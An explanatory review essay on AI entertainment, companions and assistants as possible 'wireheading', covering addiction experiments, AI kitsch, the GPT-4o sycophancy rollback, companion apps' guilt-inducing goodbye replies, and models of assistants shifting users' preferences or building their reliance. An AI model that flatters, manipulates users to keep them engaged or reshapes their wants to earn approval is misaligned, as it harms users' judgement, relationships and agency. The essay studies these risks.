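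Sora's failure is evidence against the idea that generated video would beat video made by people as soon as it looked good enough. The app had novelty, a famous owner and its own recommender, but people still went back to TikTok. Anyone who predicted in September 2025 that users would be unable to stop using Sora should be less confident now.

Sora's failure is weaker evidence against Khraishi and colleagues, who describe a model that makes the next video in response to how long someone watched the last one. Sora's users instead wrote prompts, and the app ranked the results much as TikTok ranks clips that people have filmed. The cost that contributed to Sora's failure should also fall as chips and models improve.

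AI-made clips have done better on ordinary platforms, where they compete with everything else. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) mentions a YouTube channel of such clips with 600,000 subscribers and individual videos that reached 20 million views. It also notes that 28 percent of the new music uploaded to the streaming service Deezer in September 2025 was AI-generated. But Deezer estimated that AI-generated tracks accounted for only about 0.5 percent of listening, and that much of this listening was fraudulent. People can now make vast amounts of entertainment with AI, but they have not yet shown that they prefer it.

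### Satisfying every drive

Daniel Faggella, founder of the AI research firm Emerj, observes in the firm's *Generative AI and Human Reward Systems* that ordinary attempts to feel better are "hit or miss", as when a television programme fails to entertain or music fails to quieten the mind before bed. In the much longer term, he expects AI combined with virtual reality to let people feel relaxed, confident or desired whenever they want to.

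This would be more powerful than present-day media because it would cover more needs, including achievement, friendship and romantic love, and would satisfy each of them more fully and reliably than the real world does. A person could become president in a simulation, with a crowd of AI characters applauding. Faggella thinks most people would then spend most of their lives in virtual worlds, and whoever controlled the computers would hold the real power. Like other writers on supernormal stimuli, he cites the Australian jewel beetle, whose males tried to mate with brown beer bottles. As an eventual remedy, he proposes altering human drives with brain technology, which he doesn't expect to be possible in the next few years.

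Emerj offers no experiment to support this, and parts of the argument conflict. Slot machines and feeds hold people partly because they do not satisfy reliably. If every clip were exactly what the viewer wanted, there would be no reason to search for the next good one, and a satisfied viewer might stop watching. The rat with an electrode in its septal area stopped after about a thousand presses, however long it had access.

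A company that earns money from viewing time would have a reason to avoid that outcome, because it would earn more from a product that nearly satisfied people and kept them looking. Faggella's machine, which gives people what they want, might leave them more free to do other things than a commercial feed would. His machine would become more likely if powerful AI made computing so cheap that nobody needed to sell attention. People who used it would be closer to choosing it knowingly than to drifting into it slowly.

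The writer Nir Eyal, whom Faggella interviewed, thinks that companies also have selfish reasons to limit overuse. He argues that Apple and Google added tools that help people use their phones less because customers consider such phones better products. He compares these tools to seat belts, which he says appeared in cars 17 years before the law required them. The argument applies much better to companies that sell phones than to those that sell advertising, which lose revenue when people watch less.

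### Do people want the hours they spend?

Time spent on a product is poor evidence of whether it serves people's considered preferences, but economists have found ways to tell. For "Digital Addiction" (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that measured their phone use. They spent around two and a half hours a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

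To test whether this use was habit-forming, the economists offered some participants $50 for each hour they cut from their daily average over about three weeks, or roughly $2.50 per hour avoided. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower during the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower during the three after that. If the use were not habit-forming, it should have returned to normal at once.

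Other participants could set a daily limit for each app, and any change to a limit took effect only the next day. A person with perfect self-control would have no use for such a limit, but most of these participants set limits without being paid to, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted all these results to an economic model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of the participants' use.

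That share depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a useful guide to scale. About three quarters of an hour a day, close to a third of the total, was more than people wanted to spend, though they apparently did want the rest. The limits also count against claim 4, since ordinary people adopted a commitment device and benefited from it. However, the 16 percent reduction was modest, and someone else had to design the tool and recruit people to use it.

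In an earlier experiment, before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed an average of an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised views on policy. Their well-being rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook roughly a fifth less than the comparison group.

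The typical participant still wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. People may have misjudged how they would feel without it, and many lowered their price after the break. But people can have good reasons to keep a service that slightly lowers their mood, such as hearing about a cousin's wedding. The experiment shows that Facebook was not making these users happier on average, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to use it.

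Some users stay mainly because everyone else does. For a 2023 working paper, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth asked American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram if other students stayed. But the average TikTok user would pay $28 to have all the students at their university leave, themselves included, and the average Instagram user would pay $10. The researchers told students that they might carry out these choices, so real money was at stake.

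Such users are in a trap they cannot escape through individual self-control. This resembles Dan Weijers's finding that more people would enter an experience machine if their friends had already entered theirs. With TikTok, each student seems to have feared being the only one who missed the jokes.

Generated video might weaken this trap. If each person's feed is unique, skipping last night's clips leaves nobody out, because nobody else has seen them. The lack of a shared audience may be one reason Sora's users left so easily. A wholly private feed would also have to keep people watching through the quality of its content alone.

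### Is it addiction?

Psychiatrists accept that a behaviour can be addictive without a drug. The American Psychiatric Association classified gambling disorder as an addiction in 2013, and the World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder. Neither lists an addiction to social media or AI.

Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist at Stanford, thinks short videos are addictive. She told DW that repeated stimulation makes the brain less sensitive to reward, so people need more videos "not to get high, but just to feel normal", and take less joy in a sunset or a meal with friends. This is the standard account of drug tolerance, applied to video. Many heavy users would recognise the experience she describes, but the evidence for this account is much stronger for drugs than for videos.

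Researchers are now having the same dispute about generative AI. In Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), a member of a research team writes that there is strong evidence of addictive properties, but acknowledges that other researchers prefer the phrase "problematic use". *Brainrot* (2026) treats addiction as an overlooked AI risk and notes that most proposals to curb social media addiction leave out AI services.

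One objection is that questionnaires can make almost anything look like an addiction. In 2020, Liam Satchell and colleagues adapted a social media addiction scale to ask about spending time with friends in person. By its criteria, 69 percent of participants were addicted to their friends. People may think about an activity often, enjoy it more than chores and feel bad when deprived of it simply because they like it.

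Calling Instagram use an addiction can also do harm. In a 2025 study of about 1,200 American adults who used Instagram, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood found that 18 percent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2 percent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Users felt less able to control their use when the researchers prompted them to think of it as an addiction. Most of those who thought they were addicted probably had a strong habit, which a person can often break by moving the app off the home screen or leaving the phone in another room.

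A diagnosis of addiction matters less for a forecast about wireheading than it does for a clinic. Someone could lose three hours a day to videos they don't much value without meeting any medical definition, and across a population that would be a large loss. The economists' estimates of unwanted use are therefore more informative than a count of addicts. They suggest that people spend noticeably more time on existing feeds than they want to, though far less than the sixteen hours a day of a full retreat from life.

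### Kitsch and richer entertainment

Time spent on AI entertainment is not necessarily badly spent, though the argument so far assumes it is. Kommers and Holtzman point out that people build their identity partly from stories, and that researchers who evaluate AI check its cultural output almost entirely for harm. Nobody has a good measure of whether a generated story benefited someone.

They propose the term "thick entertainment" for work that helps people make sense of their lives. They cite *Adolescence*, a 2025 television series about a 13-year-old accused of murder, which was difficult to watch but was one of Netflix's most popular programmes. Demanding work like this often has friction and ambiguity, which app designers usually try to remove. The word "thick" comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who also appears in Schüll's book. He dismissed slot machines as "stupid mechanical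 cranks", too shallow to reveal much about a culture.

AI could in principle make thick entertainment, and interactive stories might allow kinds of it that film and print do not. People already use AI for fun. In one five-week study that Kommers and Holtzman cite, participants' motivation to use AI for practical purposes levelled off after the first week at about 20 percent above its starting level. Their motivation to use it for entertainment rose for longer and levelled off at about 30 percent above.

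Current models seem better at shallow entertainment than at the deeper kind. Klinge and colleagues had GPT-4o reduce each of ten prize-winning short stories to a one-sentence premise, then write a new story from it. Readers who didn't know which was which generally enjoyed the AI stories more. When 101 readers chose the kitschier story in each pair, they picked the AI's 59.5 percent of the time. The figure was 85 percent among readers who took kitsch to mean sentimental or emotionally manipulative writing, but 32 percent among those who took it to mean bad art.

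The researchers trace this to training. A model that learns to predict the most likely next word will tend towards conventional phrasing, and further training on what people say they like pushes it towards mass appeal. The study used ten pairs of very short stories from a 2024 model, so it can't establish what later models will write. Still, people enjoyed the stories that many of them also found more manipulative, and a system trained only on enjoyment would keep producing such stories.

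Kommers and Holtzman suggest measuring what people think of an experience afterwards as well as how they respond during it. YouTube already surveys some viewers about whether a video was worth their time, so a company could train a generator on such answers. It would have far fewer answers than watch times to learn from, because every clip produces a watch time and hardly anyone fills in the survey.

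## AI companions and flattering chatbots

Much of what people want, such as affection, approval and company, comes from other people. An AI companion is a chatbot that a company offers as a friend, a partner or someone to confide in, and many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. A companion provides the pleasant parts of friendship without the demands of a human friend, who gets tired, disagrees and needs help. Companions are therefore a test of claim 2, that capable AI makes social reward easier to get, stronger and more personal.

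Many people already want AI companions. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites a company figure that Character.ai, a platform for chatting with AI characters, handled 20,000 queries a second in 2024, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. Its users spent roughly four times as long in conversation as ChatGPT users.

People can become attached even to very simple machines. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by following a few rules. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. ELIZA had no memory of her from one day to the next, and nobody had trained it on what users liked. Companies now train their chatbots on users' approval, which can make a chatbot more appealing without making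 it a better friend.

### How approval becomes flattery

Companies first train a chatbot to predict text from a huge collection of writing, then to imitate good example answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

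Users often like answers that agree with them. If training gives their approval too much weight, it produces sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. As an invented example, suppose an honest reply to someone's business plan scores 0.8 on the company's main measure of quality and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 40 percent of the total score and quality the rest, the honest reply gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery. With these numbers, the flattering reply scores higher whenever approval has more than a third of the weight.

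In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the updated model uncritically praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions. In one widely shared exchange, the model called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius" and suggested investing $30,000 in it.

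OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained the episode. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of stored memories about each user and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

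The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of them measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

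This was OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Still, the episode shows that people can approve of a model during testing and many others can find it absurd within days. It also counts a little against claim 4, that nobody will stop the drift, because users complained and the company reversed course over a weekend. But this flattery was sudden and crude, and users would be less likely to notice or object to a model that became slightly more agreeable every month.

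Some people wanted to keep even the restored GPT-4o, which was still warm and agreeable. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company soon brought it back for paying customers. By the time OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, only about 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day. That would still be several hundred thousand people, and most users had no access to it.

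### Social reward hacking

Kirk and colleagues describe a broader problem they call "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that favor short-term rewards in its objective over the user's long-term psychological well-being. The short-term reward might be a longer conversation, more personal disclosures or a higher rating. The system gets more reward by changing the person it is supposed to help, much as the kitchen robot in Sandberg and Moynihan's example gets more by pouring cleaning fluid down the sink.

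For example, a man might complain about his wife to an AI companion every evening. The companion always sympathises, and he gradually comes to prefer these conversations to talking to her. His sessions get longer and he keeps rating the companion highly while his marriage gets worse. This can happen without him or the company intending it, and Kirk and colleagues think the problem may be most worrying in that case, because there is no attacker to guard against. But some companies do see the attraction. Kirk and colleagues quote the head of Replika, a popular companion app, asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something "always there for you, that never criticises you".

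They expect the risk to grow as chatbots remember more about each user and do more tasks for them. People tend to see an interaction as a relationship when it continues over time, each side affects the other and neither side is replaceable. A chatbot with five years of memory about someone could seem to meet all three conditions, even if it feels nothing.

The definition is hard to apply, because a good friend's sympathy also makes people talk longer and feel better. The difference is in how the person's life goes afterwards, which a company can't learn from its conversation logs. Most of the evidence covers only whether chatbots flatter, whether flattery changes what people intend to do, and whether people return to chatbots that flatter them.

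### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user far more often than human advisers, who did so in 39 percent of cases. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful acts, such as putting an old supervisor's signature on new work.

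Stanford University (2026) reported that the models endorsed users 49 percent more often than humans did. The 49 percent seems to be a gap in percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design. The rates for general advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear side. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, and newer models may flatter less.

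In the most realistic of three experiments in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 Americans each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the other version, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

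The other two experiments, with 1,605 people, used imagined disputes and found larger effects. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one. In one of these experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants had a higher opinion of the advice, but flattery swayed them no more than it swayed those who thought an AI had written it.

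A flattering friend can therefore do as much harm per reply as a flattering chatbot. If AI makes things worse, it does so because it flatters more readily than a friend and is available at any hour. That fits the "cheaper" part of claim 2 better than the "stronger" part.

Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot, because people often read neutral replies as agreement. The half-point difference in willingness to make up therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism. A chatbot that told everyone they were wrong would also be a poor adviser, especially as the researchers had asked for ambiguous quarrels and some participants may have been right. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not find out whether anyone later apologised.

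### Disempowering conversations

Evidence from ordinary use avoids some of these problems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. To protect privacy, the team had AI models sort the conversations and summarise the patterns. They looked for conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, or lead the person to leave moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI.

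About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, most often because Claude validated what the user already thought. Severe potential for the other two dangers was rarer. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. Some users had Claude write every message in a courtship, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Some who sent such messages later told Claude they regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

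Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs. This supports the account of the GPT-4o episode, since a company that trains on such ratings would reward some of the conversations that users later regret. It also shows that regret is an unreliable safeguard, because people have to recognise a mistake before they can regret it.

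A rate per conversation is a poor guide to how many people are affected. Severe distortion is probably concentrated among vulnerable users who have many such conversations, so it affects far fewer people than it would if it were spread evenly. With an even spread, someone who had one conversation a day would have about a 24 percent chance of at least one severe case in a year. The analysis also covers mostly people asking for advice or help, and Claude is not a companion app, so the results don't show how people fare with a chatbot designed to be their partner.

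In earlier ratings data, moderate and severe cases became a larger share of the conversations users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this happened because the models changed, different people started leaving ratings, or users came to trust AI with more personal matters. The data do not track the same people over time, so they are not evidence that individual users became more dependent.

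### When users say goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and extras, so many of them benefit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye after four exchanges, then recorded each app's reply.

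The apps responded to 37 percent of 1,200 goodbyes with an emotional appeal. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), and others offered something to see before leaving, such as a selfie. Only Flourish, a wellness app run by a company with a legal duty to consider the public benefit, made no such appeals. The tactic is therefore evidently a result of design or training and not an inevitable part of AI friendship.

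These appeals work on people too. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, they increased activity in the chat after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. Most people do very little after an ordinary goodbye, so this could still mean only a few extra messages. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The result resembles Kent Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, although the study did not measure brain activity.

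The tactic can also hurt companies, since participants who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to stop using the app and speak badly of it. In three datasets, real users said goodbye in only about 12 to 23 percent of conversations, though more often in long ones. If apps treat real users as they treated GPT-4o, roughly 4 to 9 percent of conversations would include the tactic. De Freitas and colleagues also note that companion apps have sessions as long as those of games but lose many of their users over time.

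### Do companions make people less lonely?

Companions can relieve loneliness in the short term. In earlier experiments by De Freitas and other colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. In a week-long study, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day. It reduced their loneliness throughout the week, largely because they felt heard. The comparison with YouTube is some of the best evidence for claim 2, since it directly compares AI company with an older substitute. But the benefit was real, and a week is too short to show how companions affect people's friendships.

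Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

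On average, participants ended the month very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out that a holiday or the time of year caused either change. These averages give little support to fears that people will generally withdraw from human company, but they aren't evidence of a lasting benefit.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it than those who spent less, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so the study can't show that heavier use caused these outcomes. A breakup in the second week, for example, might make someone both feel lonelier and use ChatGPT more. Even heavy use was modest by the standards of companion apps. Participants averaged just over five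 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

The comparisons between voices are easier to interpret because people were randomly assigned to them. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and text for 4.4. Speech is slower than reading, so the fairest comparison is between the two voices, and people used the more engaging one for 36 seconds longer each day. After Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, the opposite of what we would expect if more human-like chatbots always made people more dependent. The advantage faded among those who talked for longer.

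*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or, as a comparison group, playing word games. It found that the chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships, though a trial that small could easily miss a modest effect. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it influenced their relationships more.

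In randomised trials with about 3,500 people, reported in late 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model to seek a relationship with its users to different degrees. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but showed more signs of attachment to them. Heavy use did not measurably improve emotional or social health. This is the clearest experimental sign so far that a chatbot can produce wanting without matching liking, although a month of attachment is far from addiction.

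In a two-week experiment published in 2026, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues had about 300 first-year university students in Canada exchange daily messages with a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student, or write a short journal entry. Only the students who messaged a fellow student became clearly less lonely. Tests based on a single 15-minute conversation may therefore overstate how well chatbots compare with people, because a person can become a friend, and a new student has plenty of possible friends nearby.

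None of these trials randomly assigned people to spend several hours a day with a companion, and it would be hard to justify doing so. The average effect of light use appears close to zero. The effect of heavy use, which matters more for forecasting wireheading, is unknown.

### People with nobody to talk to

The strongest defence of AI companions concerns people who have little human company to lose. Suppose an 85-year-old widow can no longer drive and speaks to her daughter only on Sundays. If she talks to a companion for two hours a day instead of watching television, she gives up no time with other people. She might enjoy the conversations, and they might help her think more clearly. Anyone who wants to take the companion away should be able to say who will visit her instead.

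A companion might also lead people back to one another. A shy man could rehearse an invitation with a chatbot and then ask a colleague to lunch. In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. More students said the chatbot had encouraged their contact with people than said it had replaced that contact. Thirty said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. But the survey had no comparison group, and it covered only people who had chosen Replika and kept using it, so anyone the chatbot had harmed might already have left.

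The main objection is that loneliness has a use. The psychologist John Cacioppo argued that it evolved to make people seek company, much as hunger makes them seek food. If an AI companion relieves the feeling without providing company, the widow may never ring her neighbour. Kirk and colleagues worry about a cycle in which lonely people become more attached to AI, and companions that never disagree leave them worse at handling disagreement with people. The experiments on quarrels give this some support, since even one flattering conversation made people less willing to make up.

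But loneliness often fails to bring people together. Some lonely people are housebound, and others have become so wary of rejection that they avoid company. The defence seems strong for both groups. The Canadian experiment suggests it is weaker for a lonely student surrounded by other lonely students.

A longer trial could show which group is larger. Researchers could recruit isolated people of different ages and randomly offer them an AI companion, a weekly call from a volunteer, or a place on a waiting list. They could train some companions to encourage users to contact other people and others to prolong conversations, to find out how much the results depend on the design. The trial would need to last at least a year and use diaries to record the hours each person spent with others.

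A trial could compare people given an AI companion with people on a waiting list for one. If both groups had the same amount of human contact, the companion would not have replaced any, and if the companion group had more, it would have helped them spend more time with other people. The result closest to wireheading would be that people with a companion had less human contact but also felt less lonely. This would look like a success in a trial that measured only loneliness.

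## AI assistants that change what people want, and the gradual loss of control

A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, caused by the system meant to serve those wants. For example, if someone who uses an AI companion sees less of other people yet feels less lonely, the companion may have caused them to stop wanting other people's company. A series of such shifts could lead people into pleasure-seeking lives even if every AI system did what they asked. Each time they asked for help, the help would change what they wanted, and they would next ask for something a little easier, until they asked mostly for entertainment.

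The same could happen to a whole society. If AI ran the economy and the government, people might lose their influence over both and be too comfortable to mind. Most research on these possibilities consists of arguments and small mathematical models, which can show how they might happen but not how likely they are.

### Whose preferences count

Companies usually train AI systems as if each user had one fixed set of preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined what happens without that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. An assistant that tries to satisfy Alice has to choose between her earlier and present wishes.

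The choice is harder if the assistant itself changed Alice's mind. An assistant whose training rewarded her future satisfaction might learn that she is happier when it soothes her worries about her health than when it keeps encouraging her to eat well. She would then eat fast food without guilt and approve of the assistant, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads from one situation to another, and the reward for each transition. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change the person's θ. Carroll and colleagues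 call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best under every reward function the person might come to have.

In their simplest example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them gains by converting him if it has at least three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than zero. The conversion changes Bob from someone who would never want to see such material into someone who always would.

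### A project or easy entertainment

The same thing can happen with material less unpleasant than a conspiracy theory. Suppose an assistant can steer a woman's free time for three years towards either a demanding project, such as writing a history of her town, or easy entertainment. She would rate the project 7 out of 10 each year. She would rate the entertainment 6 in the first year, but a year of it would change her tastes, and she would rate it 9 in the second and third.

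Let R(a, θ) be her rating of activity a when she is in cognitive state θ, and let θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ be her states in the three years. An assistant that follows her preferences in each year chooses the activity with the highest value of R(a, θ₁) + R(a, θ₂) + R(a, θ₃). One that follows her original preferences uses θ₁ for every year, and one that follows her final preferences uses θ₃.

| Preferences used | Entertainment | Project |
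|---|---|---|
| Those at the time | 6 + 9 + 9 = 24 | 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 |
| The original ones | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 |
| The final ones | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 | 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 |

If the assistant scores each year by the preferences she has that year, choosing entertainment loses one point in the first year and gains two in each later year. The assistant doesn't have to lie to her, and her ratings are sincere. But this rule rewards it for making her easier to please, just as it would for improving her life. Scoring every year by her final preferences favours entertainment even more, because it also raises the score of the first year, which she rated only a 6 at the time.

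Her original preferences look like a much worse guide if we keep the numbers and change the story, even though they may seem the safer choice. Suppose the activity she always rates 7 is watching television, and the other is learning the cello, which she finds slightly duller than television for a year and then loves. The assistant should keep her watching television if it goes by her original preferences. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story with the same mathematics as Bob's case can make the influence seem desirable.

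The danger of relying on a person's original preferences has been called "lock-in". In one example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he may just confirm what the chatbot has reinforced.

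This rule can also push people into lives they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

The cello and the entertainment differ in how the change comes about and whether the woman would approve of it after informed reflection. She could talk to cellists before she began, and she would probably be glad to become like them. She might feel differently about becoming someone who would rather watch clips than finish her book. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly express this difference, because the people in it rate actions and not changes in themselves. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such "meta-preferences", although an assistant could presumably influence those too.

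### Looking for a better rule

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a serious flaw in each. Some roughly resemble methods already in use. A recommender that learns from clicks roughly follows users' preferences at the time, while a chatbot trained on people's comparisons of finished answers follows something closer to their final preferences. Training can then reward the chatbot for flattering people.

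One possible remedy is to limit how far ahead the system plans. In the three-year example, an assistant that looked only one year ahead would choose the project every time, by 7 to 6, and the woman's tastes would never change. An assistant that looked two years ahead would choose entertainment, by 15 to 14. If she at first rated the entertainment only 1, an assistant looking three years ahead would choose the project, by 21 to 19, but one looking five years ahead would choose entertainment, by 37 to 35. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for simple cases where a person's preferences can change only once and never change back. If the change raises the average reward the system can get in the long run, a system that judges each outcome by the person's preferences at the time will have an incentive to cause the change, provided it looks far enough ahead.

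But a designer who shortens a system's horizon prevents some kinds of influence and encourages others, such as clickbait. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less later, and only a system with a longer horizon would account for that loss of trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

The most cautious of the eight rules lets the AI act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no AI. If the woman would have written her book anyway, her original preferences would rule out the entertainment, which scores 18 on them, compared with 21 for having no AI. They would also rule out the cello. In many cases the rule would prevent the AI from doing anything.

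Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Parents, for example, change what their children want all the time. But parents usually know their children well and, unlike a company that sells entertainment by the hour, have no reason to prefer a child who is easy to entertain for ten hours a day.

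### Losing agency to an obedient assistant

Many researchers hope to make AI safe by making it "intent-aligned", so that it does what people intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this is not enough. They define agency as a person's continuing ability to choose among worthwhile goals and achieve them. They reason that because other people and events help form our intentions, a powerful assistant can too. It can then satisfy someone either by solving a difficult problem or by leading the person to want something simpler and more predictable, which will often take less computation.

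Human supervision may not prevent this, because people can feel in control when they are not. Mitelut and colleagues say an intent-aligned system "passes the buck" on safety, since it looks for whatever its evaluators will accept and leaves them to notice any harm. As AI proposals grow more complicated, the evaluators will miss more. They might approve many small conveniences without noticing that, together, these leave someone unable to run their own life.

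Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems measure agency separately from satisfaction. Their formula scores each goal by how much it would contribute to the person's well-being and how able they are to achieve it, then adds up the scores. Suppose the woman's scores are 5 for writing, 4 for local politics and 6 for entertainment, a total of 15. Her assistant raises entertainment to 12, but she gets out of practice at the other two, which fall to 2 and 1. The total is still 15, so the formula would show no loss.

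To stop gains from hiding losses, Mitelut and colleagues multiply the value of any goal that has declined by a penalty factor. If the factor is one half, the new total is 12 + 1 + 0.5, or 13.5 instead of 15. But the penalty fails when a goal disappears, which is the case they introduced it for. If entertainment rises to 15 and the other goals fall to zero, the total is still 15, because half of zero is zero. Subtracting a fixed amount for each lost goal would work better.

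Mitelut and colleagues also ran simulations in which an AI could change people's goals drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. A weak but steady influence can add up if the others pull in different directions. However, the simulated people were simple learning programs, while real people have friends and habits that may limit such changes. The researchers conclude that AI systems, not humans, must increasingly judge what preserves agency, which would mean relying on AI to judge whether people depend on it too much.

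An adviser can also gain control over people without changing their goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and after a year can no longer find the way alone. In the paper's mathematical model, an adviser earns approval in each round of a conversation and can use some rounds to build the person's reliance on it. In one example, the adviser's best strategy is simply to answer if the conversation lasts fifteen rounds, but to build reliance if it lasts sixteen. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, though many users want an assistant that remembers them.

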